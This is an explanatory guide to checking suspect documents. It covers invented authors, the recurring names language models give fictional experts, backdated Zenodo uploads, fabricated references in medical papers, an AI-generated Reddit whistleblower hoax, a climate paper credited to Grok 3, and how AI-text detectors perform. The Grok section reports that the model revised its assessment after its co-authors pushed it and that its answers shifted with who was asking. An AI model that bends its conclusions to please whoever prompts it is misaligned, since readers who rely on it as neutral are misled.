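The best evidence that an author exists comes from people the author doesn't control. A working scientist normally appears on a university's staff page, in conference programs and in papers by established colleagues, while a doctor appears in a licensing register. Profiles on LinkedIn or ResearchGate, a social network for researchers, are weaker evidence because users write them themselves.

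Even a verified profile proves little. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes a ResearchGate profile that the site had verified through an email address at a Nigerian university. The profile listed 35 papers on subjects as unrelated as computer security, oil refining and farming, and nobody had cited any of them. The address shows that someone had access to a university account, but not that they did the research.

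The institution can be fake as well. Brzozowski and Chung found a website for a Toronto therapy practice whose staff portraits loaded directly from Unsplash, a library of free stock photographs. Searching for the institution independently is therefore safer than following the document's link. For a clinic, the licensing register is better evidence than the staff page.

An author who can't be found online may still be real. Students, retired engineers and people who have changed their names can be hard to find. A phone call to the institution's main number often establishes whether the author exists, though it takes longer than a search.

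### Names that language models repeat

Sometimes the author's name is a clue. Maiberg had earlier reported on Research Gold, a company that promised human-written medical research but supplied AI-generated work. Its founder and lead methodologist was also called Elena Vasquez, and the company removed her from its site after the story appeared.

To explain such coincidences, Brzozowski and Chung asked 20 versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT for fictional experts. Each model got 30 prompts for a single expert, and many got 30 more for a pair. Claude and Gemini also got 30 for a trio. No prompt included a name. The table gives the highest rates for each family of models.

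| Model family | Recurring names | Named when asked for one expert | Both named when asked for two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen | 67% | 23% |
| Gemini | Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova | 93% | 37% |
| GPT | Elara Voss, with no regular partner | 23% | None |

One Claude model, Opus 4, also added a third colleague, Amara Okafor or Amara Okonkwo, in up to 20% of its trios.

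The names repeat because models assign a large share of the probability to a few names when generating one for an expert. Each name also affects the probabilities for the next, so "Elena Vasquez" can make "Marcus Chen" more likely. Claude Sonnet 4 never named Chen when the researchers asked for one expert, but it named him in 30% of its answers when they asked for two.

The two names are linked, but less strongly than Brzozowski and Chung's phrase "far exceed chance" implies. In Sonnet 4's 30 answers about pairs, Vasquez appeared 18 times and Chen 9 times. They appeared together in seven answers, compared with the five or six expected if the names were independent. Across all nine Claude versions they appeared together 26 times, about twice the 13 expected by chance. Some of that excess may come from a habit of pairing a woman with a man.

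The reason the models favor these names is uncertain. One suggestion is that the names are unusually common in the training data. The software developer Guillaume Laforge found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 descriptions of science-fiction books. Differences in the stories that companies use for later training might explain why Claude's experts have regular partners and GPT's do not, but nobody has tested this.

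The names appear in suspicious places. On ResearchGate, the number of pages combining two of the surnames rose to 62 in April 2026, while combinations of comparable ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 a month.

Real people are called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, so either name is only a reason to look for the person in the stated field and at the stated institution. Some website templates also use these names in sample customer reviews, and a site owner may have forgotten to replace them.

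The signal also weakens as models change. When Brzozowski and Chung asked for one expert, Elena Vasquez appeared in 20 of 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4 but in only 2 of 30 from Sonnet 4.6. They attribute the decline to deliberate suppression by Anthropic, although a change in training data could have had the same effect. They also note that the first name Priya has begun to replace Elena. Their tests ended in May 2026, so they don't cover later models.

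Using a name to identify the model behind a text is riskier still. On ResearchGate, the surnames associated with all three model families became more common together in December 2025, not after each model's release. Brzozowski told Maiberg that the names may soon spread between models, as companies train new models on web pages that contain the names.

### The journal, the DOI and the date

A reader can look up a journal in Crossref, the registry through which most academic publishers issue DOIs, or by its ISSN, the serial number that identifies a periodical. The title and the ISSN have to match. For example, a website for the "Journal of Functional Materials" displays an ISSN that belongs to *Gongneng Cailiao*, a Chinese journal whose English title is *Functional Materials*. The DOIs on that website do not resolve.

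Anyone with a free Zenodo account can get a working DOI for a document, so a DOI doesn't prove that a journal published it. Zenodo's DOIs begin with 10.5281/zenodo. If a document with one of these is presented as a journal article, the reader should look for the journal's own copy.

Brzozowski and Chung found a large group of such documents by searching Zenodo for two journal titles they had seen on papers by the invented authors, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. Neither title has an exact match in Crossref. The search returned 1,661 records, including six genuine papers from a journal with a similar name, which had publishers' DOIs. The other 1,655 had only Zenodo DOIs.

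Conflicting dates exposed the scheme. Zenodo lets uploaders enter a document's publication date themselves, and these uploaders had entered years from 2020 to 2023. But Zenodo registers each DOI with an organization called DataCite, whose server records the time automatically, and uploaders can't change that record. It showed March or April 2026 for 99% of the documents. Such papers had previously appeared once or twice a month, but in those two months they averaged more than 25 a day, which strongly suggests automation. A false date of 2021 also makes a paper look too old for ChatGPT to have written it.

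Anyone can look up DataCite's timestamp, but a gap between the two dates doesn't prove fraud on its own. A researcher who uploads her own old article in 2026 creates the same gap. Her record would normally link to the publisher's version, as the six genuine ones did, but none of the 1,655 did. When the journals also don't exist and the records are uploaded in bulk, an innocent explanation is very unlikely.

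It is less certain that a language model wrote all of the papers. Elena Vasquez, the most frequent author even though the researchers had not searched for her name, appeared on only 77 of the 1,655 papers. Liam Chen appeared on 74, but that name did not recur in the model tests. The upload rate and the false dates show a mass operation, but they don't identify the software used for each text.

### Whether the references exist and support the claim

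The librarian Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that checking a reference means asking whether the cited work exists and whether it supports the claim. The irrelevant references in Májovský's ChatGPT article are to real works, but those works don't support the claims.

A reader can check that a work exists by searching for its exact title in Crossref or PubMed, the main index of medical research, and comparing the authors, year and DOI with those in the reference. Recognizing an author's name is not enough, since models often attach real researchers to invented papers. An entry in Google Scholar is not enough either, because the site sometimes creates entries for works just because other papers cite them. Chatbots can make a similar mistake. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about one nonexistent paper, it described the paper as real and pointed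 to a web page that cited it.

Checking a few references at random is often enough to find a fake one. Four of the 17 in Májovský's article did not exist, so a reader who checked five at random would have had a 79% chance of finding at least one. If only one of 30 references is fake, checking five finds it 17% of the time. To find out whether the sources support the document, it is better to choose the references behind its main claim and read at least their abstracts.

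About one in four references in medical journals contains some error, so a wrong year or page number doesn't mean someone invented the reference. An invented reference doesn't prove that AI wrote the document either. Tay found citations of the nonexistent paper in articles dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, although he doubts those dates are reliable.

### Fabricated references in medical journals

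Invented references also appear in respectable publications. In a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles.

CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how Topaz's software checked for fabricated references. The software retrieved the database record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the title and other details given in the paper. Filters removed harmless mismatches, such as shortened titles. The software then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a reference as fabricated if the work was in none of them, and as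 an ordinary error if the work existed under a different identifier.

The audit classed 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, or about one in 24,000, and found them in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), the university's own announcement, confirms that these rates are per 10,000 papers, not per 10,000 references.

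The share of papers affected is lower, since one paper can contain several fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a share of one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

The software's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it classed as fabricated were not. That would be roughly 360 of the 4,046, or about 1.5 per 10,000 papers if spread evenly over the period, far too few to explain the rise. The team did not measure how many fakes the software missed. The team also left out references without PubMed identifiers, as Practical Neurology points out, so the true number of fabricated references is probably higher.

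The audit can't establish what caused the increase. The increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the first widely used chatbots would have reached print, but businesses that sell fraudulent papers may also have contributed. Careless use of AI is a likely cause in many cases, since 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fake references. Topaz had made this mistake himself. He told Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机* ("AI brings on a crisis in biomedical research"), that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checked every reference, yet the journal's editor questioned one that turned out not to exist.

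One fake reference in a long list is weak evidence that nobody did the underlying work, but many are much stronger evidence. In a 2025 surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references that an audit could check did not exist. The fake references still fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. Many were recent, and corrections can take months, but readers had no warning in the meantime. A paper published in a journal has passed some review, but that doesn't mean anyone checked its references.

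### What repositories and publishers do about it

Repositories differ in how strictly they control submissions. Maiberg reports that arXiv, which hosts preprints mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, now bans authors for a year if it catches them submitting AI-generated work. Since late 2025, its computer science section has also required review articles and position papers to pass peer review elsewhere first. A ban may deter researchers who need to publish under their own names, but it matters much less to someone who can invent another author.

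Zenodo is far more open. All 1,655 papers with false dates still had active DOIs in May 2026. A check at upload could have flagged them, because a single Crossref query shows that the claimed journals have no entry. The check would also flag some small but genuine journals that don't use Crossref, so someone would have to review the results.

Topaz wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review. He told Lin that the technology is ready and that the obstacles are cost and established routines. He expects cleaning up published papers to be harder because no institution is willing to take responsibility for it.

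## Checking what the document says: two cases

An anonymous leak has no named author or reference list to check. Checking authors and references can also be inadequate when a paper's human authors and most of its references are real. In both cases, someone has to judge the contents. A fake internal report about food delivery and a climate paper credited to the chatbot Grok 3 show how much a non-specialist can check.

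### The food-delivery whistleblower

On January 2, 2026, a new Reddit account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession by someone claiming to be a software engineer about to leave a large, unnamed food-delivery company. The writer said the company delayed ordinary orders so that paid "priority" orders would look faster, spent a customer fee on lobbying against drivers' unions, and gave each driver a "desperation score". Drivers who quickly accepted badly paid jobs reportedly got a high score, and the app then stopped offering them better ones. The post received about 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it had more than 36 million views on X.

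The technology journalist Casey Newton describes his exchange with the poster in Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. The poster replied to Newton's first message within nine minutes. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the poster sent a picture of an Uber Eats employee badge with the personal details covered. The next morning, the poster sent an 18-page report titled "AllocNet-T: High-Dimensional Temporal Supply State Modeling". It carried the name of an Uber behavioral economics division, a date in October 2024 and the word "Confidential" on every page.

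The report fooled Newton at first. Its charts, diagrams and formulas resembled those in AI papers he had read and, he admits, perhaps half understood. He couldn't tell that the technical parts were nonsense. He was also eager for a scoop. He writes that for most of his career, the time needed to put together such a document would have made it seem credible.

The poster's behavior then made Newton suspicious. The poster said that other reporters had the document too, asked when Newton would publish, and couldn't suggest a colleague who might help him understand it. Newton checked the badge picture with Gemini, which can detect Google's watermark, and the result indicated that Google AI had generated or edited most or all of it. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the poster wrote "Thats ok. Bye" and later deleted the messaging account. Uber confirmed that Uber Eats-branded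 badges do not exist, according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*.

Newton was lucky that the badge was made with a Google tool. *The DoorDash Deep Throat scam lays bare our new era of untruthiness* (Parmar, 2026) points out that the poster might have escaped detection by using another company's image generator. Asking for a phone call works regardless of the software. Business Insider's Alex Bitter asked for one, and the poster refused. A real whistleblower might also refuse out of fear, so a refusal leaves the story unproven but doesn't show that it is false.

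The writing style was a weaker clue than the badge, which a real employee would have had little reason to invent. The post was in much better English than the poster's messages, and detectors gave conflicting results on whether a machine had written it. But commenters on Slashdot noted that a frightened employee might ask a chatbot to rewrite a complaint so that nobody could recognize the style.

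Nobody has established the poster's motive. According to Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam*, Alex Schultz of the publication Hard Reset, who received the same report, believes the aim was to defame Uber Eats. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, told Newton he assumed it was a prank.

### The paper credited to Grok 3

The climate paper is by Cohler, Legates and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis*, and its first author is "Grok 3 beta". The human co-authors include David Legates, a retired geography professor, and Willie Soon, an astrophysicist and longtime critic of mainstream climate science. They make five main claims:

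- Human emissions are only about 4% of the carbon dioxide that enters the air each year, and the gas leaves again within about four years.
- Changes in temperature come before changes in carbon dioxide, which suggests that warming raises carbon dioxide and not the reverse.
- Climate models match measured temperatures poorly.
- Changes in the sun's output could explain between half and all of the observed warming.
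- Adjustments to weather-station records exaggerate the warming.

These claims are older than Grok, but the byline was new. *Flooding the academic zone with shit?* (Acquier and Cossey, 2025) describes how the paper's promoters used the byline to argue that the paper was objective. A blog post by Robert Malone, a well-known source of false claims about vaccines, drew more than a million views and helped the paper spread.

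According to the paper's section on author contributions, Grok wrote the whole manuscript but revised its assessment after the co-authors pointed out that it had omitted recent papers by Soon and the physicist Hermann Harde. They also corrected "numerous inaccuracies" in its references. Harde is the editor-in-chief of the journal that published the paper, and he co-wrote 9 of the paper's 47 references. A model's agreement is not independent evidence if people can keep asking it to reconsider until it agrees. The co-authors have not published their prompts or Grok's first assessment, so outsiders can't tell how much their steering changed the conclusion.

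Promoters also called the paper "peer-reviewed". The journal, *Science of Climate Change*, accepted it 12 days after submission. On its website, the journal promises at least two reviewers for each article, according to Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?*, but the co-authors thank only "a reviewer and the editor-in-chief". The journal's stated aim is to publish work that contradicts the hypotheses of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research. Science Feedback could not find the journal in three databases of scientific literature. This review gives readers very little reason to trust the paper, especially since the editor's own work was among the evidence. The paper could still be sound, since a quick review can be good and a journal with an agenda can publish good work.

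Science Feedback also counts the AI byline against the paper, because software cannot take responsibility for what it writes. Barring AI authors is a sensible rule for journals, but an AI byline doesn't show whether the contents are right. Claude's paper on the invariant subspace problem has an AI byline too, and its proof is correct.

### Fit with the supposed purpose

People write working documents for particular readers. An engineer who designs a system for assigning deliveries writes for the colleagues who have to build it. The AllocNet-T report was supposedly such a document, yet it contained a long section on evading regulators, which those colleagues would not have needed.

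The climate paper is structured like a new analysis. Its methods section describes calculating R², a measure of how closely two sets of numbers vary together, to compare individual model runs with observations. But the results section cites earlier papers for its R² values and includes no calculation that a reader could repeat. The journal labels the article a review, and reviews normally summarize other people's work, but a review would not need the calculations described in the methods section.

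Another part of the results rates the likelihood of five scenarios for future population, policy and energy use. These ratings have no bearing on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet. A chatbot asked for a thorough paper will readily add such material, although human authors pad their papers too.

### Explaining too much

The Uber report supported every allegation in the Reddit post, including those with no obvious connection to the desperation score. It described automated "Greyballing", an apparent reference to Greyball, a real tool Uber once used to hide from regulators. It ended with plans to find distressed drivers through their Apple Watches and to listen for crying through their phones. An employee who wanted to prove all this would probably have needed several documents from different departments. A single report that covered everything looked as if someone had written it to match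 the post.

Many readers drew the opposite conclusion, because the allegations fit what they already knew. In 2025 DoorDash paid more than $16 million to settle a New York lawsuit over claims that it had used tips to lower drivers' base pay, without admitting wrongdoing. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, whose institute has studied the surveillance of Amazon's delivery drivers, told Parmar that she would have believed the post. But a hoaxer can read the same news stories, and a language model was probably trained on them. A fake is therefore about as likely as a real leak to resemble past misconduct.

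The climate paper's explanations undermine each other. Cohler and colleagues argue that adjusted records exaggerate the warming, but also that warming drives the rise in carbon dioxide. Less warming would have released less carbon dioxide. They put the release at 0.2 parts per million for each 0.1°C. At that rate, even 1.1°C of warming, the top of the range they attribute to the IPCC, would account for only about 2 of the 140 parts per million added since 1750.

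### What a specialist notices

Newton showed the Uber report to a former engineer at a ridesharing company, who found various mistakes. The engineer explained that companies run experiments and describe the results in narrowly focused documents, and that they don't put sinister plans in writing. But some companies have, as in a genuine 1969 tobacco company memo that contains the line "Doubt is our product". Open talk of misconduct is a reason for suspicion, but a mismatch with how engineers normally write is a stronger one.

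A climate scientist would also question some of the numbers in the Grok paper. It puts human emissions since 1750 at 2,000 billion tons of carbon and current emissions at 10 billion tons a year. Reaching that total would take 200 years at the current rate, yet emissions were far lower for most of the period. The IPCC's figure is about 2,400 billion tons of carbon *dioxide*, which contains only about 650 billion tons of carbon, so someone probably confused the units. The error is more likely careless than deceitful, because it makes human emissions look larger, which does not help the paper's case. It also suggests that the reviewer and editor did not check the numbers closely.

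Readers can find some errors without specialist knowledge. The paper says that fossil fuels have fallen from 80% to 60% of the energy mix since 2000. They still supply about 80% worldwide, according to published energy statistics.

### Checking one central claim

Few readers have time to check every claim in a long document. Checking one is usually enough, if the argument depends on that claim and people with no stake in it can confirm it.

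In the Reddit post, the claim about priority delivery was a good one to check. The post said the fee "does nothing to speed you up", as quoted by The Independent. Harry Campbell, founder of the website The Rideshare Guy, disagreed in Restaurant Business' *A dubious Reddit post about food delivery strikes a nerve*. He said that when a driver carries several orders, customers who paid for priority get theirs first. Drivers make these trips every day, so many people outside the companies could contradict him if he were wrong.

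Placing a priority order and an ordinary one at the same moment would have been a less useful test. The priority order should arrive first whether the company speeds up priority orders or, as the post claimed, slows down ordinary ones. Campbell's point shows that priority delivery has some effect. It doesn't rule out that some company also delays ordinary orders, but the post offered no genuine evidence of that.

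The denials from the companies are weaker evidence because the companies had reputations to protect. DoorDash (2026) rejected five of the claims and said it does not combine its "Express" orders with others. Its chief executive, Tony Xu, asked why a company would charge for faster delivery and not make it faster, and one possible reason is that customers couldn't tell the difference.

The climate paper's 4% argument is also easy to check, with the paper's own figures. Let *E* be the carbon that people emit in a year, *A* the increase in the amount of carbon in the air, and *N* everything that nature releases minus everything it absorbs. Then

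*A* = *E* + *N*, so *N* = *A* − *E*.

Cohler and colleagues equate a rise of 140 parts per million with 298 billion tons of carbon, or about 2.1 billion tons for each part per million. They report a rise of 2 parts per million from 2019 to 2020, which makes *A* about 4.3 billion tons. They put emissions at 10 billion tons a year, with a drop of 0.7 billion during the 2020 lockdowns, so *E* is about 9.3. That makes *N* about −5, so oceans and land absorbed 5 billion tons more than they released that year and can't have been the source of the increase.

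The 4% figure is roughly right, but it compares human emissions only with what nature releases and leaves out what nature absorbs. Similarly, a person who pays $10 a month into a joint account may supply only 4% of the deposits. If the other holders together withdraw $5 more than they deposit each month, all the growth in the balance comes from that person.

A molecule of carbon dioxide leaves the air after a few years, but another from the ocean or from plants usually replaces it. The IPCC's much longer estimate is for how long the *extra* carbon dioxide takes to disappear, so the short stay of each molecule doesn't support the argument.

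The claim about the sun is harder for an outsider to judge. Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist, told AFP that the study behind it relies on a single outlying reconstruction of the sun's past output. Schmidt says in Jacob's *Experts warn ‘AI-written’ paper is latest spin on climate change denial* that researchers who recently re-examined that reconstruction found it to be "completely made up". Testing his statement would mean going through the solar records. A reader who cannot do that can still use the carbon sum to reject the paper's first claim.

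### The co-authors' defense

In a press release reproduced in Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*, the co-authors demanded that AFP retract its article. They said the paper had no outside funding and that Soon's former employer had managed the oil-company money his critics mention. They also pointed to their 47 sources and challenged the critics to a public debate. Their reply on funding concerns Soon's financial interests and doesn't affect the carbon sum.

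Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates scientific misconduct, had objected that the paper included no prompts. The co-authors called this a double standard, arguing that nobody asks human scientists to reveal their thought processes. But a prompt is an instruction from one author to another, which makes it part of the method. The claim of neutrality depends on those instructions, which only the co-authors have seen.

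They have a stronger argument against Mark Neff, an environmental scientist who told AFP that language models cannot reason and that their output is not research. The invariant subspace proof shows that a model can do original research, though not that Grok did any here.

Both sides also argued over Grok's own response to the paper. On March 23, 2025, Grok's official account on X denied writing it and called it "scientifically unsound". The co-authors replied that this was an outdated version of Grok, but Black Dot Research's *Has a new AI-authored paper proven that climate change is a “scam”?* describes it as the same version. The version hardly matters, because a chatbot answering the public normally has no record of what it wrote in someone else's session. Grok 3 also drafted the press release defending the paper, according to a note at the end of the release. Its output seems to have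 depended on who was asking, which is a good reason not to treat its byline as a sign of neutrality.

### Writing and refuting

Newton estimates that software can now generate a report like AllocNet-T within minutes and a badge within seconds. Exposing the fakes took him most of a weekend, with help from the former engineer. Reporters at Business Insider, The Verge and Hard Reset also exchanged messages with the poster. If the report took ten minutes to produce and four reporters each spent four hours on it, checking it took 96 times as long as producing it. The hours are assumptions, but the ratio would still be large if they were several times too high.

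Companies also spent time on the hoax. DoorDash published its reply on January 3, although the post had not named the company. Its head of corporate affairs, Elizabeth Jarvis-Shean, told Axios (*DoorDash responds to AI hoax*) that it would have responded the same way had it known the post was fake. Some news outlets had lent the allegations credibility, according to *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* (Jones, 2026).

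The climate paper took much longer to write, at least ten days. Its reference list shows that the authors consulted several datasets on February 24, 2025, and they submitted the paper on March 6. Much of that time may have gone into correcting Grok's references, which someone who cared less about accuracy could have skipped.

Acquier and Cossey connect such papers with Brandolini's law, an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The factor of ten isn't based on measurements, and people can create a similar burden without AI. In 2025, five researchers took two months to write a 140-page report for the US Department of Energy that played down the harm from greenhouse gases. Carbon Brief needed dozens of climate scientists to check it.

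The imbalance is smaller when one decisive error is enough to refute a document. Someone who knows which numbers to compare can do the carbon sum in a few minutes, and scientists had answered the 4% argument long before Grok repeated it. A chatbot can also help find the error. This Is Not Cool's *Latest Use of AI* (2025) reports that when a blogger asked Grok about the paper, Grok replied that accumulated carbon dioxide matters, not the yearly flow. But a reader would still need some way to check that answer, since Grok had also written the paper.

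Researchers who could quickly refute such a paper may choose not to. Acquier and Cossey warn that replying publicly can expose researchers to threats and make a settled question look open. They expect most academics to rely on journal rankings and lists of predatory publishers to keep such papers out of their own work, which would do little to protect people who come across one on social media.

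## Testing whether a machine wrote the text

A detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. Running one takes seconds, while checking a document's claims can take hours. The Verge tried several on the food-delivery whistleblower's post, and Slashdot quotes the results. Copyleaks, GPTZero and Pangram rated the 586-word post as likely to be AI-generated, as did the chatbots Gemini and Claude. ZeroGPT and QuillBot classed it as human-written, and ChatGPT's answer was in between.

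Products sold as AI detectors can work in quite different ways, and some flag human writing hundreds of times as often as others. QuillBot and Pangram gave opposite answers, so someone who had tried only one of them would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they chose.

### How predictable each word is

The simplest detectors run a document through a language model, note the probability it assigns to each token, and combine these probabilities into a score called log-perplexity:

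log PPL = −(log *p*<sub>1</sub> + log *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + log *p*<sub>L</sub>) / *L*

Here *L* is the number of tokens, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of the token at position *i*. The score would be 0.69 if every token had a one-in-two chance, and 2.30 if every token had a one-in-ten chance. Language models mostly produce likely words, so their text tends to score low, and the detector flags anything below a set threshold.

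The detector can mistake machine text for human writing because it doesn't have the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer was natural enough given the request, but without the request it looked so improbable that it scored well above the average for human writing.

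Human writing can also be very predictable, especially formal academic prose. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have played much part. The four detectors that rely on simple predictability scores flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts. At the standard setting, a flag from such a detector is therefore not useful evidence that a machine wrote this kind of text.

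### Comparing two models

Binoculars, the method that Hans and colleagues proposed, corrects for an odd subject by using two closely related models. It divides the document's log-perplexity by a second number, the log cross-perplexity:

*B* = log PPL / log X-PPL

To get the second number, the software compares the two models' predictions at each position in the text. It averages how improbable each possible next token is under one model, weighted by that token's probability under the other. A strange subject raises both numbers, so it largely cancels out of the ratio, which mainly reflects how far the actual words depart from what a model would have chosen. Human writing scores around 1, and the detector flags anything below about 0.9. The capybara passage scored 0.73.

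In 2024 the detector Binoculars identified more than 90% of ChatGPT's text in several collections while flagging only 0.01% of human texts. It was less reliable on famous passages, which appear many times in models' training data. Of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried, 3 were misclassified as machine-written, including the US Constitution, which scored 0.76. Anyone testing a document should therefore remove long quotations first.

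Those detection rates are out of date. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found that Binoculars caught all 30 articles by GPT-4o at its more sensitive setting, but only 2 of 30 by OpenAI's later model o1-pro when the prompt included instructions for avoiding the usual signs of AI writing.

### Training on paired texts

Most of the better commercial detectors are classifiers, neural networks that learn from examples to distinguish human writing from machine writing. Developers collect texts that people wrote before 2022 and have language models write a counterpart to each, on the same topic and at a similar length. Because the pairs match in subject, the network has to rely on differences in the writing. The trained network gives any new text a score between 0 and 1.

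Pangram Labs reported 99% accuracy for its classifier in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), higher than any rival it tested. These figures come from the company's own benchmark and deserve some caution, but later independent tests have largely supported the ranking.

A yes-or-no classifier can't properly label a draft that a person wrote and a chatbot polished. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training a network on edited texts too. The researchers gave language models 303 editing instructions, such as "Fix any mistakes" and "Make it more descriptive", and measured how much each edited version differed from the original. The network learned to estimate that difference from the edited version alone. It correctly sorted texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-written 90% of the time, compared with 75% for GPTZero on the same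 test. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Pangram.

AI detectors usually return only a label and a score, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out, so an accused writer has nothing specific to answer. A plagiarism checker, by contrast, can show the passage that someone copied.

### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot can give reasons for its verdict, but until recently those reasons were of little use. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models from the past two years the same prompt, which asked for specific observations and quotations before a verdict. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who had written the prose 55% of the time, little better than guessing. GPT-5.2, from 2025, was correct 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 now reaches 94%.

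The best chatbots now detect machine-written text as well as the best dedicated detectors. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. GPT-6.1 Sol performed about as well as Gemini and cost $27 per 1,000 documents, against $376 for Pangram. A Pangram employee co-wrote the study, but the company has no obvious reason to exaggerate the ability of a cheaper competitor.

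This changes how one should judge the literary magazine *Granta*, which many people mocked in May 2026 for asking Claude whether a prize-winning story it had published was written with AI. The story's author had been accused of using AI and was later cleared. Desai and colleagues conclude that the magazine was "just a few months early".

A chatbot usually can't look up whether it wrote something for another user, so it has to be asked to analyze the text. Accuracy also depends on the model. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) tested 15 models. Some older ones labeled nearly everything human, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B often flagged human writing as AI-written. Most of the newest made few errors of either kind.

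### Accuracy by length and type of text

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) provide the most useful independent comparison of commercial detectors. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four language models write a counterpart to each. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the false positive rate, the share of human texts wrongly flagged. The second is the share of machine texts missed for whichever model was hardest to detect.

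| Text, with average length | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon review, 80 words | 0.5% / 0.5% | 2.4% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 1.6% |
| Restaurant review, 133 words | 0.8% / 2.0% | 1.0% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% |
| Blog post, 199 words | 0% / 1.0% | 0.5% / 4.5% | 0% / 2.1% |
| News article, 460 words | 0.1% / 0.3% | 1.0% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 1.0% |
| Résumé, 790 words | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0% |
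| Novel excerpt, 967 words | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% |

An open-source detector from the GPT-2 era, still available online, flagged between 31% and 78% of the human texts as machine-written. The commercial figures slightly overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector using the same passages they tested it on.

Moving a detector's threshold trades false accusations against missed machine texts. Jabarian and Imas suggest setting a limit on false accusations and then comparing how many machine texts each detector misses within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, Pangram missed at most 0.4% of machine texts and OriginalityAI missed up to 23%. GPTZero could meet the limit only by flagging nothing.

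Error rates are harder to measure outside a benchmark. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors to flag 1% of human benchmark texts, but they flagged a larger share of web pages from before ChatGPT. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles, and in 108 of those cases only Pangram flagged the article. Nobody knows which of these articles AI wrote, so the disagreement could reflect Pangram's false alarms or GPTZero's misses, though misses are more likely given GPTZero's record in other tests.

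A detector's false positive rate also depends on which results are counted as AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on college application essays from before ChatGPT. False positives were rare when only the label "AI" counted, but GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" results and less confident ones were counted too.

### What share of flags is right

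A low false positive rate does not guarantee that most flags are right, because that also depends on how much of the tested material is machine-written. Suppose a platform runs a detector on 10,000 posts, of which 10% are machine-written. The detector catches 90% of the machine-written posts and has a false positive rate of 1%.

- Of the 1,000 machine-written posts, it flags 900.
- Of the 9,000 human posts, it flags 90.
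- That makes 990 flags, of which 91% are right.

If only 1% of the posts are machine-written, the detector flags 90 of those 100 posts but also 99 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 48% of the 189 flags are right, although the detector is the same. (The flags also make machine text look almost twice as common as it is, an error that researchers have to correct when they estimate how much of it there is.)

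In general, if *p* is the share of machine-written texts, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

The next table keeps *s* at 90% and varies the other two. The 0.01% column is roughly the rate Desai and colleagues measured for Gemini, and the 2.5% column is the rate Jabarian and Imas measured for Pangram on restaurant reviews under 50 words.

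| Machine-written share | *f* = 0.01% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% | 99% | 97% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 91% | 80% |
| 1% | 99% | 48% | 27% |

The best detectors have thus removed much of this problem for long English texts, but not for short ones. The first row also shows why it helps to trace a page before testing its posts. If a page's history suggests that a company is mass-producing its stories, a flag on one of them is much more likely to be right than a flag on a post picked at random.

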